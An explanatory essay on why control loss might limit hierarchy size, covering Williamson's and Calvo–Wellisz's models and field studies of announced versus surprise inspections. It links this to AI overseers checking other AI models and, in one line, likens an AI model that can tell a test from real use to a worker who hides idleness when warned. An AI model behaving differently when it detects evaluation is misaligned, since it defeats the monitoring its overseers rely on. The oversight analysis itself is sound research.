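# Random Unannounced Supervision and Whether Control Loss Limits the Size of Hierarchies

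## What is control loss, and why was it thought to limit the size of a hierarchy?

A hierarchy is an organization, such as a company, ministry or army, in which most members answer to someone above them and many also direct people below. Economists have long asked what keeps hierarchies from growing without end. One of their answers is control loss, which means that each level fails to carry out some of what the top intends, and these failures compound as levels are added. Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) turned this idea into a model in which a firm has a definite best size. In 1978 Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed that the limit disappears in their own model if supervisors check people at times those people cannot predict. Economists have disputed that result and its assumptions since. It now bears on a newer kind of hierarchy, in which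 AI models check the work of other AI models and people can inspect only a small sample.

Ronald Coase asked in 1937, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" A firm that runs one plant at a profit can presumably build another and hire the staff for it. It can buy more land, machines and labour, but it cannot buy more of the attention of the person at the top. Mookherjee (2009) reports in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of the theory, that many people regard this attention as one of the main limits on firm size, and that economists have found it hard to model. In the 1930s, P. Sargant Florence thought no organization would prove too large for a single leader to control, while Austin Robinson held that the cost of coordinating a firm rises with its size.

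### Why a growing firm adds layers

An office-cleaning company, for example, might start with an owner who does all the cleaning herself. When business improves, she hires five cleaners, briefs them each evening and visits the offices to check the results. The company now has two layers, or levels of hierarchy. Her span of control, the number of subordinates she oversees directly, is five.

She could oversee six or seven cleaners, but each would get less of her time, and at some point she would no longer know what state the offices were in. If she wins enough contracts for 25 cleaners, she hires five supervisors, each in charge of five cleaners, and oversees the supervisors instead. The company's depth, the number of layers it has, is now three. With 125 cleaners, it needs a fourth layer. As long as nobody can oversee more than five people, the company can keep growing only by adding layers.

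A wider span means fewer layers. A hundred cleaners need four layers if each manager can handle five people, and three if each can handle ten. But a manager with ten subordinates has half as much time for each as a manager with five.

Five is a realistic figure. Harter's *Span of Control* reports Gallup survey results in which the median American manager leads a team of about five or six. The average is higher because a minority of teams are very large. It was 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier.

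Real firms also add layers as they grow. *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) sorted the employees of most French manufacturing firms into at most four layers by occupation, for the years 2002 to 2007. Firms with higher value added were more likely to add a layer, and they usually added only one, next to their existing layers. Large American companies have many more layers. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) inferred layers from the job moves in employees' online resumes, and found an average of 9.5 and a median of 8 across some 3,100 public companies. The number of layers rose strongly with the number of employees.

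Control loss is the share of intended work or effort that is lost between one layer of a hierarchy and the next. Suppose it is 10 percent, so that the supervisors achieve 90 percent of what the owner wants, and the cleaners achieve 90 percent of what the supervisors want. The owner then gets 0.90 × 0.90, or 81 percent, of the work she intended. With four layers instead of three she gets 73 percent, and with seven she gets 53 percent.

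### Williamson's model

Williamson set this loss against the gain from having more workers. In the simplest version, which Mookherjee sets out, five numbers describe the firm:

- s, the span of control, the same for every manager
- a, the share of control that survives each step down the hierarchy, so that control loss is 1 − a
- b, the ratio of wages in one layer to wages in the layer below
- P, the price of a unit of output after the cost of materials
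- w, the wage of a production worker

The owner chooses n, the number of layers. There is one person in layer 1, s people in layer 2, and s^(n−1) production workers at the bottom. Each worker would produce one unit if control were perfect. Since only a share a survives each of the n − 1 steps between the top and the bottom, output is (as)^(n−1) and revenue is P(as)^(n−1). Layer i has s^(i−1) people, each earning w·b^(n−i). Profit is therefore

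profit(n) = P(as)^(n−1) − w × [the sum of s^(i−1)·b^(n−i) for i = 1 to n]

Suppose the cleaning company has s = 5, b = 1.5, P = 2, w = 1 and a = 0.90. With three layers, the 25 cleaners cost 25, the five supervisors cost 1.5 each and the owner draws 2.25, for a wage bill of 34.75. Revenue is 2 × 4.5², or 40.5, so profit is 5.75. A fourth layer raises revenue to 182.25, but it also raises the wage bill to 177.125, and profit falls to 5.125. A fifth layer would cause a heavy loss, so the owner earns the most profit with three.

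The table repeats the calculation for a = 0.95, with everything else unchanged.

| Layers | Production workers | Wage bill | Profit if a = 0.90 | Profit if a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 25 | 34.75 | **5.75** | 10.38 |
| 4 | 125 | 177.13 | 5.13 | 37.22 |
| 5 | 625 | 890.69 | −70.56 | 127.45 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 4,461.03 | −770.47 | 375.10 |
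| 7 | 15,625 | 22,316.55 | −5,709.02 | **655.07** |
| 8 | 78,125 | 111,599.82 | −36,865.93 | −2,484.62 |

Cutting control loss from 10 percent to 5 percent increases the best depth from three layers to seven. The best size, counting managers, increases from 31 people to 19,531.

A supervisor earns 1.5 and oversees five cleaners, so supervision costs 0.30 per cleaner. The next layer up costs 0.09 per cleaner, the one above that 0.027, and so on. However many layers the company adds, these amounts never total more than 0.43, so a cleaner and all the management above her cost at most 1.43. (Martin Beckmann had earlier modelled the cost of such a pyramid of managers, without control loss.) If control were perfect, each cleaner would bring in 2, leaving a profit of at least 0.57. The company could then keep adding layers profitably forever, so managers' salaries alone do not limit its size in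 this model.

Control loss does limit the company's size. Revenue per cleaner is 2a^(n−1), which shrinks with every layer, while cost per cleaner levels off just below 1.43. The company starts to lose money once less than about 71 percent of the intended work gets done. At a = 0.90 that happens with the fifth layer, and at a = 0.95 with the eighth. Any value of a below 1 eventually produces a loss, because a number smaller than 1 multiplied by itself often enough falls below any threshold. This is the core of the argument that control loss limits the size of hierarchies.

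### How firm is the limit?

Treating n as a continuous variable, and dropping a term that hardly matters in a deep firm, gives a formula for the best depth:

n* = 1 + (1/ln a) × [ln(w/P) + ln(s/(s − b)) + ln(ln s / ln(as))]

For the cleaning company it yields 3.55 when a = 0.90 and 6.93 when a = 0.95, and comparing the neighbouring whole numbers gives three and seven layers. The result is sensitive to a because the factor 1/ln a grows without bound in magnitude as a approaches 1. The number of workers grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a modest change in a has an enormous effect on size. Price and span matter much less. At a = 0.90, either raising the price by 10 percent or increasing the span from five to six adds one layer.

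At a = 0.97, the best depth is 11 layers and the company has about twelve million people, far more than any real company employs. At a = 0.99, the best depth is 34 layers, and the company would need more cleaners than there are people in the world. The model still implies a limit in these cases, but something else would stop the company from growing before it got there. So the model supports the claim that control loss limits real organizations only if the loss at each layer is fairly large, and we need evidence from outside the model to know how large it is.

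That evidence would need to be very precise. Eight layers, the median in Ewens and Giroud's data, is the best depth for the cleaning company only if a is between roughly 0.955 and 0.960, and it is hard to imagine anyone measuring control to within half a percentage point. If the value of a is free to vary, the model can fit almost any size of firm, so the existence of a large firm is only weak evidence against it.

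The same sensitivity makes better monitoring look extremely valuable. *The Headless Firm* (2026) considers the implication that companies could grow if they used AI to monitor their staff and so reduced control loss. But for fast-changing fields such as medicine, law and software engineering, it predicts the opposite, because it expects AI to cut the cost of dealing with outside firms faster than it cuts control loss.

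### What the model takes as given

Williamson took a and b as given, as Mookherjee points out. Much of the later theoretical work tries to explain them through the incentives of supervisors and workers, but Mookherjee judges that it has not yet fully succeeded.

Williamson supported a with an analogy from psychology. In experiments published in 1920 and 1932, Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story or an argument along a chain, each person repeating it to the next. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some conclusions were reversed. In a version with pictures, eighteen people redrew a line drawing of an owl, each working from the previous sketch, and the last sketch was recognizably a cat. The participants often believed they had left out nothing important.

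Instructions travel down from the owner of a firm, and reports on the state of the offices travel up to her, so with each added layer both are retold once more. The owner also has limited capacity. She was already fully occupied before the company grew, so she can take in news of the new contracts only by giving up detail about the old ones. Her instructions become less detailed for the same reason.

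Williamson thought control loss would occur even in a company where everyone shared the owner's aims and worked hard, and he expected it to be worse where they did not. He discussed shirking and self-interest as further sources of loss, but his formal model uses a single number for loss from all sources. The source matters when choosing a remedy. An unannounced visit may deter a cleaner from leaving early, but it does much less for one who has misunderstood which floors to clean, unless the visitor notices the mistake and corrects it.

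The analogy is also weaker than the experiments. Bartlett's participants worked only from the version they had just received, whereas a supervisor can ask the owner what she meant, read the contract, or telephone the client, and the owner can go and look at an office. Williamson's assumption that losses accumulate strictly from layer to layer, with nothing that systematically makes up for them, is reasonable for a message nobody can check against the original. If people can check, a may be much closer to 1, and the figures for 0.97 and 0.99 show how much difference that makes.

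The fixed span is also a simplification, and Williamson relaxed it in an extended version where control per subordinate falls as the span widens. He used the form a = exp(−ks²), with k constant. If k is such that a manager with five subordinates keeps 95 percent of control, one with ten keeps only 81 percent. The owner must then choose between a few wide layers, which lose a lot of control at each step, and many narrow ones, which lose less at each step but need more managers. In this version, larger firms have more layers and narrower spans. Mookherjee cautions that this result seems to depend on the form chosen.

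The same arithmetic arises when developers use AI evaluators, meaning AI models that grade, review or monitor the output of other AI models, and then place further evaluators above them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such design, recursive reward modelling, in which a higher-level model oversees each model that scores work, with human judgement at the top. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies span of control to the number of AI agents one person can reliably oversee. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses chains of AI overseers in which every step must succeed, so the probabilities of success are multiplied together, much as *a* is multiplied at each level of the cleaning company. In these chains, however, an extra level can also help by narrowing the gap in ability between each overseer and the system it oversees.

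## How can random supervision keep effort from falling as layers are added?

Williamson assumed a fixed share of control. In Calvo and Wellisz's *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), people instead choose how hard to work, based on their pay and the chance that someone will check them. Goubko and Mishin (2008), in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, credit Calvo and Wellisz with first treating the design of a hierarchy as a formal problem, in which the owner chooses the number of workers, the number of layers, and the span and wage in each layer to maximize profit. Calvo and Wellisz did not solve that problem outright, but they proved that loss of control does not limit a firm's size when checks are unpredictable. It may still do so if employees can tell when someone is monitoring them.

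The proof relies on the fact that one supervisor can keep several people working through surprise visits. If five cleaners each know they have a one in five chance of being checked, and that they will lose their pay if caught idle, all five may work the whole week. One week of a supervisor's time then produces five weeks of cleaning. Someone has to check the supervisor too, but surprise visits also work on her and on the person who checks her.

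### The model

Everyone the owner can hire is alike. Each person values pay, dislikes effort, and will take the job only if it leaves her at least as well off as her best alternative. Her effort, a, is the share of the week that she actually works, from 0 to 1. A cleaner brings in revenue of P × a, where P is the revenue from a cleaner who works the whole week.

Supervisors do no cleaning and divide their working time equally among their subordinates. A supervisor with five subordinates gives each of them a fifth of a week if she works full time and a tenth if she works half the week. The more time she gives someone, the higher the checking probability, p, which in this model is the chance that she finds out how much of the week that person worked.

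The full-time wage is w. If a check shows that someone worked a share a of the week, the owner pays her a × w and withholds the rest. If nobody checked her, the owner presumes that she worked the full week and pays her w. Each employee therefore chooses a to make the following as large as possible:

p × u(wa) + (1 − p) × u(w) − v(a)

Here u is the value she places on her pay and v(a) is the burden of her effort. Extra work raises her pay only if she is checked, but it tires her either way. Unless she works the full week or not at all, she works until p × w × u′(wa) = v′(a). The left side is what she expects to lose by working slightly less, and the right side is the relief she would get. A higher checking probability raises the left side, so she works more.

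A single surprise visit can have the same effect, on average, as watching a worker all week. A cleaner who works 60 percent of the week has a 40 percent chance of being away when a visitor arrives at a random moment. If she loses her whole wage when she is found absent, she loses 40 percent of it on average, the same as if the visitor had watched her all week and docked her pay for the time she was away. This breaks down if she can guess when the visitor will come.

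### Why an owner supervising alone reaches a limit

If the owner of the cleaning company divides her week equally among n cleaners, each gets 1/n of it. Suppose that the checking probability p equals that fraction, that cleaners care only about their average pay, and that v(a) = a²/2. A cleaner then works a share p × w of the week, up to the full week, where w is the wage. Let P be 7 and w be 5.

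With five cleaners, the checking probability is 1/5 and everyone works full time. Revenue is 35, wages are 25 and the owner earns 10. If she hires five more, the checking probability falls to 1/10 and each cleaner works half the week, so revenue stays at 35. But on average nine of the ten go unchecked and collect full pay, so wages rise to 47.5. With 20 cleaners, each works a quarter of the week, revenue is still 35, and wages exceed 96.

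To get ten cleaners to work full time, she would have to pay each of them 10, but each brings in only 7. With eight or more cleaners, no wage gives her a profit.

The same thing happens in the general model. As n grows, the checking probability shrinks towards zero and takes effort with it, while the owner still has to pay everyone enough to keep them from leaving. A firm in which the owner does all the checking therefore has a best size. Call that number of employees n₁, and let w₁, p₁ and a₁ be the wage, checking probability and effort that go with it. The owner's profit is then

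π₁ = n₁ × (P × a₁ − W₁)

where W₁ is the average amount she pays per employee, after deductions from those she catches.

### Copying the arrangement in every layer

Now the owner hires n₁ supervisors instead of n₁ cleaners. She offers them the wage w₁ and divides her week among them as before. Since people are alike and supervising is as tiring as cleaning, each supervisor faces the same choice a cleaner did, and so works the same share of the week, a₁.

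Each supervisor therefore has a fraction a₁ of each week to spend on checking. She takes on a₁ × n₁ subordinates, so each gets 1/n₁ of a week of her time, the same as each cleaner got from the owner in the original firm. The checking probability is therefore again p₁, and since the wage is again w₁, effort is again a₁. The owner can add a third layer of employees, a fourth and so on in the same way, and the cleaners at the bottom will still work as hard as they would if the owner were checking them herself.

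Suppose that the best one-layer firm has ten employees who each work 90 percent of the week. With three layers of employees, the owner oversees ten people, each of them oversees nine, and each of those oversees nine more. The 810 cleaners at the bottom still work 90 percent of the week. In Williamson's model, a 10 percent loss at each of three steps would leave only 73 percent of the intended work. Supervisors also fall 10 percent short in Calvo and Wellisz's model, but the loss does not compound. Because of the shortfall, a hired supervisor can handle nine people where the owner could handle ten, so the company needs a few more supervisors.

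The result does not require control loss to be small. The proof would still hold if everyone worked only 60 percent of the week, provided that the one-layer firm was profitable enough. *The Headless Firm* cites the result for the idea that unpredictable audits by AI might make control loss lower than Williamson's model suggests.

When the owner adds a layer, everyone who had been cleaning becomes a supervisor, and new people do the cleaning below them. Each new supervisor stops bringing in P × a₁ from cleaning but provides a₁ of a week of supervision. A full week of supervision is worth π₁, which is what the owner earned by spending her own week supervising cleaners. So each promotion changes profit by a₁ × (π₁ − P), which is positive only if π₁ is greater than P.

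In symbols, let B be the number of cleaners in the new bottom layer. The old bottom layer had B/(a₁n₁) people, whom the company still pays. The change in profit is

P × a₁ × [B − B/(a₁n₁)] − B × W₁ = (B/n₁) × (π₁ − P)

If π₁ is greater than P, each new layer adds to profit, and adds more than the layer before it, because B grows each time. B grows because n₁ cleaners can leave a profit above P only if together they do more than one full-time cleaner's work, which means a₁ × n₁ is more than 1. Profit therefore rises without limit as the owner adds layers.

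P is what the owner would bring in by cleaning full time, so the condition means that she gains by supervising others instead. If she does, she also gains from every further layer. Mookherjee, who sets out this proof, concludes that incentive problems do not necessarily cause the kind of control loss that limits a firm's size. The proof assumes that P and the wage needed to attract people stay the same however large the company becomes. It only has to find a hierarchy that can grow forever with rising profit, because the best possible hierarchy must do at least as well.

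### An all-or-nothing illustration

*The Theory of the Firm* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1987) simplifies the model by assuming that people either work the full week or do nothing. Checks are always accurate, and anyone caught doing nothing loses her whole wage. The figures below are invented to illustrate this version.

Suppose that every supervisor, including the owner, has a span of five and a checking probability of 1/5, and that a week of effort costs an employee 1. If she works, she ends up with w − 1. If she does nothing, she keeps the wage unless someone checks her, so she gets (4/5) × w on average. Working is at least as good if

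w − 1 ≥ (4/5) × w, or (1/5) × w ≥ 1

The lowest wage that gets her to work is therefore 5. More generally, a worker has no incentive to misbehave if the checking probability times the loss when caught is at least the gain from misconduct. This is the deterrence condition. In this example, the loss is her wage and the gain is the effort she saves. The condition does not depend on the number of layers above her, so it is just as easy to meet at the bottom of a tall hierarchy as a short one.

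The table shows the company's profit as it adds layers. The layers include only employees, so in the first row the owner oversees the cleaners herself.

| Layers of employees | Cleaners | All employees | Wage bill | Profit if P = 7 | Profit if P = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 | 150 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 125 | 155 | 775 | 100 | −25 |
| 4 | 625 | 780 | 3,900 | 475 | −150 |

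When P is 7, the one-layer profit of 10 exceeds P, and profit grows with every added layer. When P is 6, the one-layer profit is 5. The owner would earn more by cleaning offices herself, which brings in 6, and each layer she adds reduces profit further.

But the second case depends on fixing the span at five. If the owner can choose the span, and the checking probability is 1 divided by the span, then the wage has to equal the span. With P at 6 and a span of three, each cleaner needs a wage of only 3, and three cleaners leave a profit of 9. That is more than 6, so adding layers now raises profit. A second layer with the same span raises it to 18, and a third to 45.

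If the owner can choose the span, she should keep adding layers when a full-time cleaner brings in more than four times the cost of the cleaner's effort, and work alone otherwise. Holmstrom and Tirole find it unsatisfying that the best size is either one person or infinity, and they warn that the conclusion is very sensitive to assumptions about how checking works.

Random supervision is also an expensive way to get people to work. Each employee receives 5 for effort that costs her 1. With four layers, the company pays 3,900 for effort that costs its employees 780. It pays the extra 3,120 because it checks each person only one time in five. If the owner could impose any penalty, she could check very rarely and pay almost no premium. Holmstrom and Tirole rule that out by assuming limited liability, which here means the owner can withhold the wage but take nothing more.

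### Why identical people earn different wages

The replication argument uses the same wage for everyone because that makes the proof easy. A profit-maximizing owner would pay more in the upper layers, even though everyone is equally able and every job is equally hard.

To see why, suppose P is 7 again and the owner can choose a different span for each layer. A supervisor with s cleaners checks each with probability 1/s, so each needs a wage of s. Together the cleaners leave s × (7 − s) after their wages. This is largest, at 12, with three or four cleaners. Suppose the supervisor has four cleaners, who earn 4 each.

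The owner now decides how many such supervisors to oversee. Each brings in 12 before her own pay. If the owner has s supervisors, each needs a wage of s, and the owner keeps s × (12 − s). Profit is highest with six supervisors, at 36, compared with 25 when every span was five. The supervisors then earn 6 each and the cleaners earn 4.

The owner gives each supervisor less attention than a supervisor gives each cleaner, because an extra supervisor is worth more to the owner than an extra cleaner. But someone who is checked less often must have more to lose if she is caught shirking, so the owner must pay supervisors more. With a third layer of employees, the owner would oversee 18 managers and pay each 18. Each manager would oversee six supervisors, who would still earn 6.

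Calvo and Wellisz offered this as a reason why pay rises with rank among people who are essentially identical. Real managers also differ in ability, which is another reason for pay to rise with rank. Holmstrom and Tirole point out that a mistake high up does more damage, so it makes sense to put the most able people there. In a 1979 extension of the model, Calvo and Wellisz let ability vary and found the same pattern. Higher pay at the top of a firm is therefore weak evidence that managers need a larger reward because their superiors check them less often.

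### What the model assumes

The model assumes that supervisors report honestly what they find. Goubko and Mishin make the same assumption in their own model, reasoning that a manager gains nothing by lying because her pay depends on her own effort, as reported by her superior, and not on what she reports about others. But she also loses nothing by lying, and a cleaner about to lose a wage of 5 would willingly give her supervisor part of it to keep quiet. Mookherjee notes that the model leaves out such collusion, in which a supervisor and a subordinate agree to hide or alter what the supervisor found. Supervisors may also have a reason to exaggerate failures, as Holmstrom and Tirole observe, if their pay depends on how many they record.

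The model assumes that inspections are accurate, so a hard-working cleaner never loses pay by mistake and an idle one never passes a check. If inspectors made these mistakes, the link between effort and pay would be weaker.

The model also assumes that a superior can observe how much supervising someone has done, though it is easier to see whether a floor is clean than whether a supervisor paid attention on her rounds. *On Control Losses in Hierarchies* (1996), a survey of this literature, finds that most of the models assume supervisory effort is observable, if imperfectly. However, Calvo and Wellisz's result does not seem to depend on this assumption. Mookherjee describes two later models that drop it. In one, by Datta, a supervisor's superior judges her by the output of the workers under her. In the other, by Tsumagari, supervisors have overlapping territories and the firm compares their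 reports. In both models, firms can still grow without limit under conditions that Mookherjee considers reasonable.

Even if effort is observable, every layer depends on the one above it. The cleaners work because supervisors check them, and the supervisors check them because someone checks the supervisors. In the all-or-nothing version, if one person stops working, everyone below her stops too. Suppose one of the five people who report to the owner in the four-layer company stops working, and her subordinates know it. The 125 cleaners below her stop work and revenue falls by 875, but the wage bill barely changes because hardly anyone has been caught. The company goes from a profit of 475 to a loss of about 400.

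In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) study this dependence in research and engineering teams, where colleagues judge each other's work. Someone who neglects her own task learns nothing that would help her judge anyone else's. If two colleagues monitor each other, each may shirk because she expects the other to. To prevent this, the leader first uses her own knowledge to judge the person whose task is closest to what she knows. That person then has a reason to work, so the leader can use that person's report to judge the next person, and so on down a chain. Calvo and Wellisz's hierarchy already has this form, because the owner at the top keeps the profit and so needs no supervisor.

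Random supervision works only if the employer keeps its word. The owner in the example could save 5 by claiming that a cleaner who worked all week had been idle, and if cleaners expect her to do this, they have less reason to work. Holmstrom and Tirole discuss one remedy, which is to fix the total amount of prizes in advance and let supervisors decide only who receives them. The employer then saves nothing by understating anyone's work. The owner must also keep paying for checks even when everyone is working and the checks find nothing, so she must be able to commit to a checking rule in advance.

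In this model, supervisors matter only through the effort they induce. They pass on no instructions, make no decisions and solve no problems. Every cleaner already knows which floors to clean. The result therefore answers the argument that shirking must compound from layer to layer, but it doesn't address Williamson's point about distorted messages. Losses could compound again in the model in Qian's (1994) *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, where a supervisor's effort affects revenue other than through her subordinates' effort, though Mookherjee finds it unclear why it should.

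Finally, employees respond to expected pay. They know the checking probability, multiply it by what they stand to lose, and compare the result with the cost of effort. The lowest wage that works leaves no room for error in this calculation. If a cleaner thinks her chance of a check is 1 in 10 when it is really 1 in 5, she expects to lose 0.5 by being idle. Effort costs her 1, so she does nothing, even though her supervisor checks as often as the model requires.

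## What happens when people can tell when they will be checked?

Calvo and Wellisz also considered employees who know exactly when someone is watching them. In this case, a cleaner works while her supervisor is in the room and stops when the supervisor leaves. She therefore works only for the share of the week that her supervisor watches her, and the limit on the firm's size returns.

Suppose the company wants each of its 100 cleaners to work 80 percent of the week. Supervisors must watch each cleaner for that long, which takes 80 full weeks of supervision. That could mean 80 supervisors working full time, or 100 working 80 percent of the time. Either way, the supervisors also work only while someone watches them, so every layer above them must supply another 80 weeks. The owner, at the top, would also have to supply 80 weeks of supervision but has only one week available.

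In general, as Mookherjee explains, n cleaners who each work a fraction a of the week require at least a × n weeks of the owner's time, so a × n cannot be more than 1. But a × n is also the total cleaning the company does, so however many people the owner hires, they will do no more cleaning than she could do alone, and she has to pay them. In this extreme case, she should not hire anyone.

The limit arises because an hour of supervision produces only an hour of work. Surprise visits avoid this problem, and so would watching several people at once. If every supervisor could watch two subordinates at a time, the 100 cleaners would need 40 weeks of supervision from the layer above them, which would need 20 weeks from the next, and so on. The seventh layer would supply less than one week, which the owner could manage herself. Therefore, when people know when they will be checked, this limits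 the firm's size only if supervisors also have to watch them more or less one by one.

### When some checks come as a surprise and others do not

Most real checks are partly predictable. A cleaner, for example, may hear the supervisor's car on some evenings and not on others. The all-or-nothing example, in which a week of effort costs an employee 1 and anyone caught idle loses her wage, can show how much warning a growing company can tolerate.

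Let q be the share of visits that a cleaner notices in time to look busy. The chance of catching an idle cleaner falls from p to p × (1 − q), so the deterrence condition becomes

p × (1 − q) × w ≥ 1

If a supervisor has a span of s and checks each worker with probability 1/s, the lowest wage that gets a worker to work is s/(1 − q), where q is the share of visits she notices in advance. With a span of five, noticing half the visits doubles that wage from 5 to 10, which is more than the 7 she brings in.

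The owner can respond by giving each supervisor fewer cleaners. At q = 0.4, a span of two requires a wage of 3.33, and two cleaners leave 7.33 after wages. The owner could earn 7 by cleaning full time, so adding layers is still slightly more profitable. Once cleaners notice more than about 43 percent of visits, no span leaves as much as 7, and the owner earns more by cleaning alone. If spans need not be whole numbers, the company can grow without limit as long as P × (1 − q) is greater than 4, where P is the revenue from a full-time cleaner.

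In this example, a few warnings make supervision more expensive but don't limit the company's size. With too many warnings, the company has no reason to hire anyone. An AI model that could tell a test from ordinary use would be like the cleaner who hears the car.

### What a warning does to an inspection

Inspectors usually find fewer problems when people expect them. People may fix problems shortly before the visit or hide them, or the inspection may take a form that makes problems harder to see. People who know that nobody will surprise them may also take less care the rest of the time, which is a loss of deterrence. An inspector's report cannot distinguish problems that were fixed from problems that were missed, and it provides little evidence about deterrence because it covers only the time of the visit.

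Restaurant inspections offer a way to measure the effect of a short warning. Health inspectors in Los Angeles County and Las Vegas arrive unannounced, but hotels, casinos and shopping malls often contain several restaurants. When an inspector starts at one restaurant, staff at the others can guess that they may be next.

Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 9,545 inspections of 1,913 Los Angeles establishments that share a building with others. He compared each establishment's results on days when it had the building's only inspection with its results on days when inspectors visited several places there and the first visit could warn the others. On the days with a single inspection, inspectors found about 8 percent more violations, and 16 percent more of the most serious kind. Serious violations were rare, so the 16 percent amounts to about three more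 per hundred inspections. These figures probably understate the effect of a warning, because the records do not give the order of visits, and some establishments counted as warned must have been inspected first.

Las Vegas records when each inspection starts. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) covers 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants there between 2014 and early 2020. When a restaurant was the inspector's first stop in the building, it received 21 percent more demerits than when it came later. It also had 31 percent more critical violations, which bear directly on foodborne illness, and 15 percent more violations in the next most serious category. These figures again compare each restaurant with itself and adjust for the inspector and the time of the visit. The unadjusted gap in demerits was 46 percent, so much of it came from other differences between the inspections.

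Staff seem to have used the warning to fix violations before the inspector arrived, which was too late to help customers who had eaten there earlier in the day. The effect was concentrated in violations that staff could fix quickly. There was no significant difference for imminent health hazards, many of which would take longer to fix. Tired inspectors might also find fewer violations at later stops, but Makofske's tests largely rule this out.

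Restaurants averaged 5.7 demerits when they had a warning and, by this estimate, would have had about 6.9 without one. Both figures are within the ten demerits that an A grade normally allows. So the restaurants were unlike the cleaners in Calvo and Wellisz's announced version, who do nothing unless someone is watching. But the Las Vegas results don't show what would happen if every inspection came with notice. Staff can fix only some problems while an inspector is next door, and all these restaurants knew that the next inspection might come without warning.

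### When inspectors make appointments

Because of the pandemic, Maricopa County, Arizona, began in May 2020 to use video calls, scheduled in advance, to inspect kitchens that served vulnerable people, such as those in hospitals and nursing homes. Most other food establishments continued to receive ordinary visits, and *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) used them as a comparison group.

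Unlike an in-person visit, a video inspection happens at a time the kitchen staff know in advance, and the inspector sees only what the camera shows. To separate these effects, Makofske tracked five violations that inspectors detect with a test, both in person and by video. Video inspections found 53 percent fewer of these than expected, relative to the level before the pandemic rules. The drop disappeared entirely when inspectors next came in person. The camera's limited view should matter little for these five violations, so the drop is good evidence that staff used the notice to avoid detection. It does not show whether they fixed the problems for the day or concealed them.

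The total number of violations recorded fell by 41 percent during video inspections. At the first in-person visit afterwards, inspectors found 28 percent more violations than the average before the change. If kitchens had only tidied up for the calls and otherwise carried on as before, the count should have returned to its old level. The excess suggests that they took less care once they stopped expecting surprise visits, which is how Makofske interprets it. Some of the increase may instead reflect poor detection. Nobody tells a kitchen to fix a problem that the camera misses, so such problems could build up even if staff were as careful as ever.

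### Learning the inspectors' timetable

Researchers in Chile measured deterrence more directly, by sending people to observe behaviour when no inspector was present. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a popular and badly overfished species, every September, when the fish breed. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service to vary how it enforced the ban in 2015. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

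Fish vendors in Chile travel between outdoor markets in fixed groups and sell at each market on set days. The researchers randomly chose 83 of 106 groups for enforcement. For 39 of these, inspectors followed a regular timetable, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m. For the other 44, the researchers changed the days from week to week but not the number of visits. They separately varied whether inspectors came once or twice a week.

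Surveyors posed as shoppers and tried to buy hake, asking for it even if none was on display. Unpredictable visits reduced the chance that a stall would sell them hake by 19 percentage points compared with groups that had no enforcement. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Since the measure includes hidden fish and comes from undercover shoppers, it reflects what vendors were selling and not just what inspectors found.

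Vendors appear to have learned where and when inspectors came. The same vendor sold more hake at markets where she had not met an inspector than at markets where she had, and the same was true of weekdays. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because the fisheries service chose which of a group's markets to visit, partly for its own convenience.

Vendors also learned how to pass inspections. Some hid hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed it was from August, before the ban. Inspectors were more lenient about "frozen" hake, though many vendors admitted to the shoppers that it was fresh. In the groups with enforcement, about 7 percent of vendors sold supposedly frozen hake and 3 percent sold hidden hake. In markets more than ten kilometres from any enforcement, nobody did either. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls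 that still sold hake in the enforcement areas were hiding it or selling it as frozen.

Because of these tricks, counting only the fish on display would have overstated the programme's effect. In groups that received enforcement but no publicity campaign, sales of visible fresh hake fell by 18 points. When hidden and frozen fish are included, the fall is 13 points and no longer statistically significant. An unpredictable schedule makes it harder to guess when an inspector will come, but she may still not check the cooler for hidden fish.

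Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that frequent visits can backfire because vendors learn more about how inspectors work from each one. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by 7, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Their model also implies that the advantage of less frequent visits is temporary, because more visits deter more sales once vendors have learned everything they can about the inspectors.

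Unpredictability has a drawback too, because inspectors have to be on call for longer. Unpredictability may also not be the best policy when there are very few inspectors. In the same model, visits spread evenly over two markets may deter nobody, while the same number of visits to one market could at least stop sales there.

### Hospitals that did no better with notice

The main evidence on the other side comes from Danish hospitals. Accreditation surveys, in which outside experts check whether a hospital meets agreed standards, usually come with 6 to 12 months' notice. Critics complain that hospitals make themselves look better than usual for the surveys. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) tested this complaint in a randomized trial with 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals.

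The organizers gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its managers and let them all assume that the surveyors would come two days before it. The surveyors came on that day at 11 hospitals and about three months earlier at the other 12. They judged each hospital on 113 indicators, some in several departments, and made about 16,000 assessments. Hospitals fell short on 3.5 percent of assessments when they expected the surveyors and on 4.0 percent when they did not. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 points fewer failures in the unannounced group to 2.5 points more.

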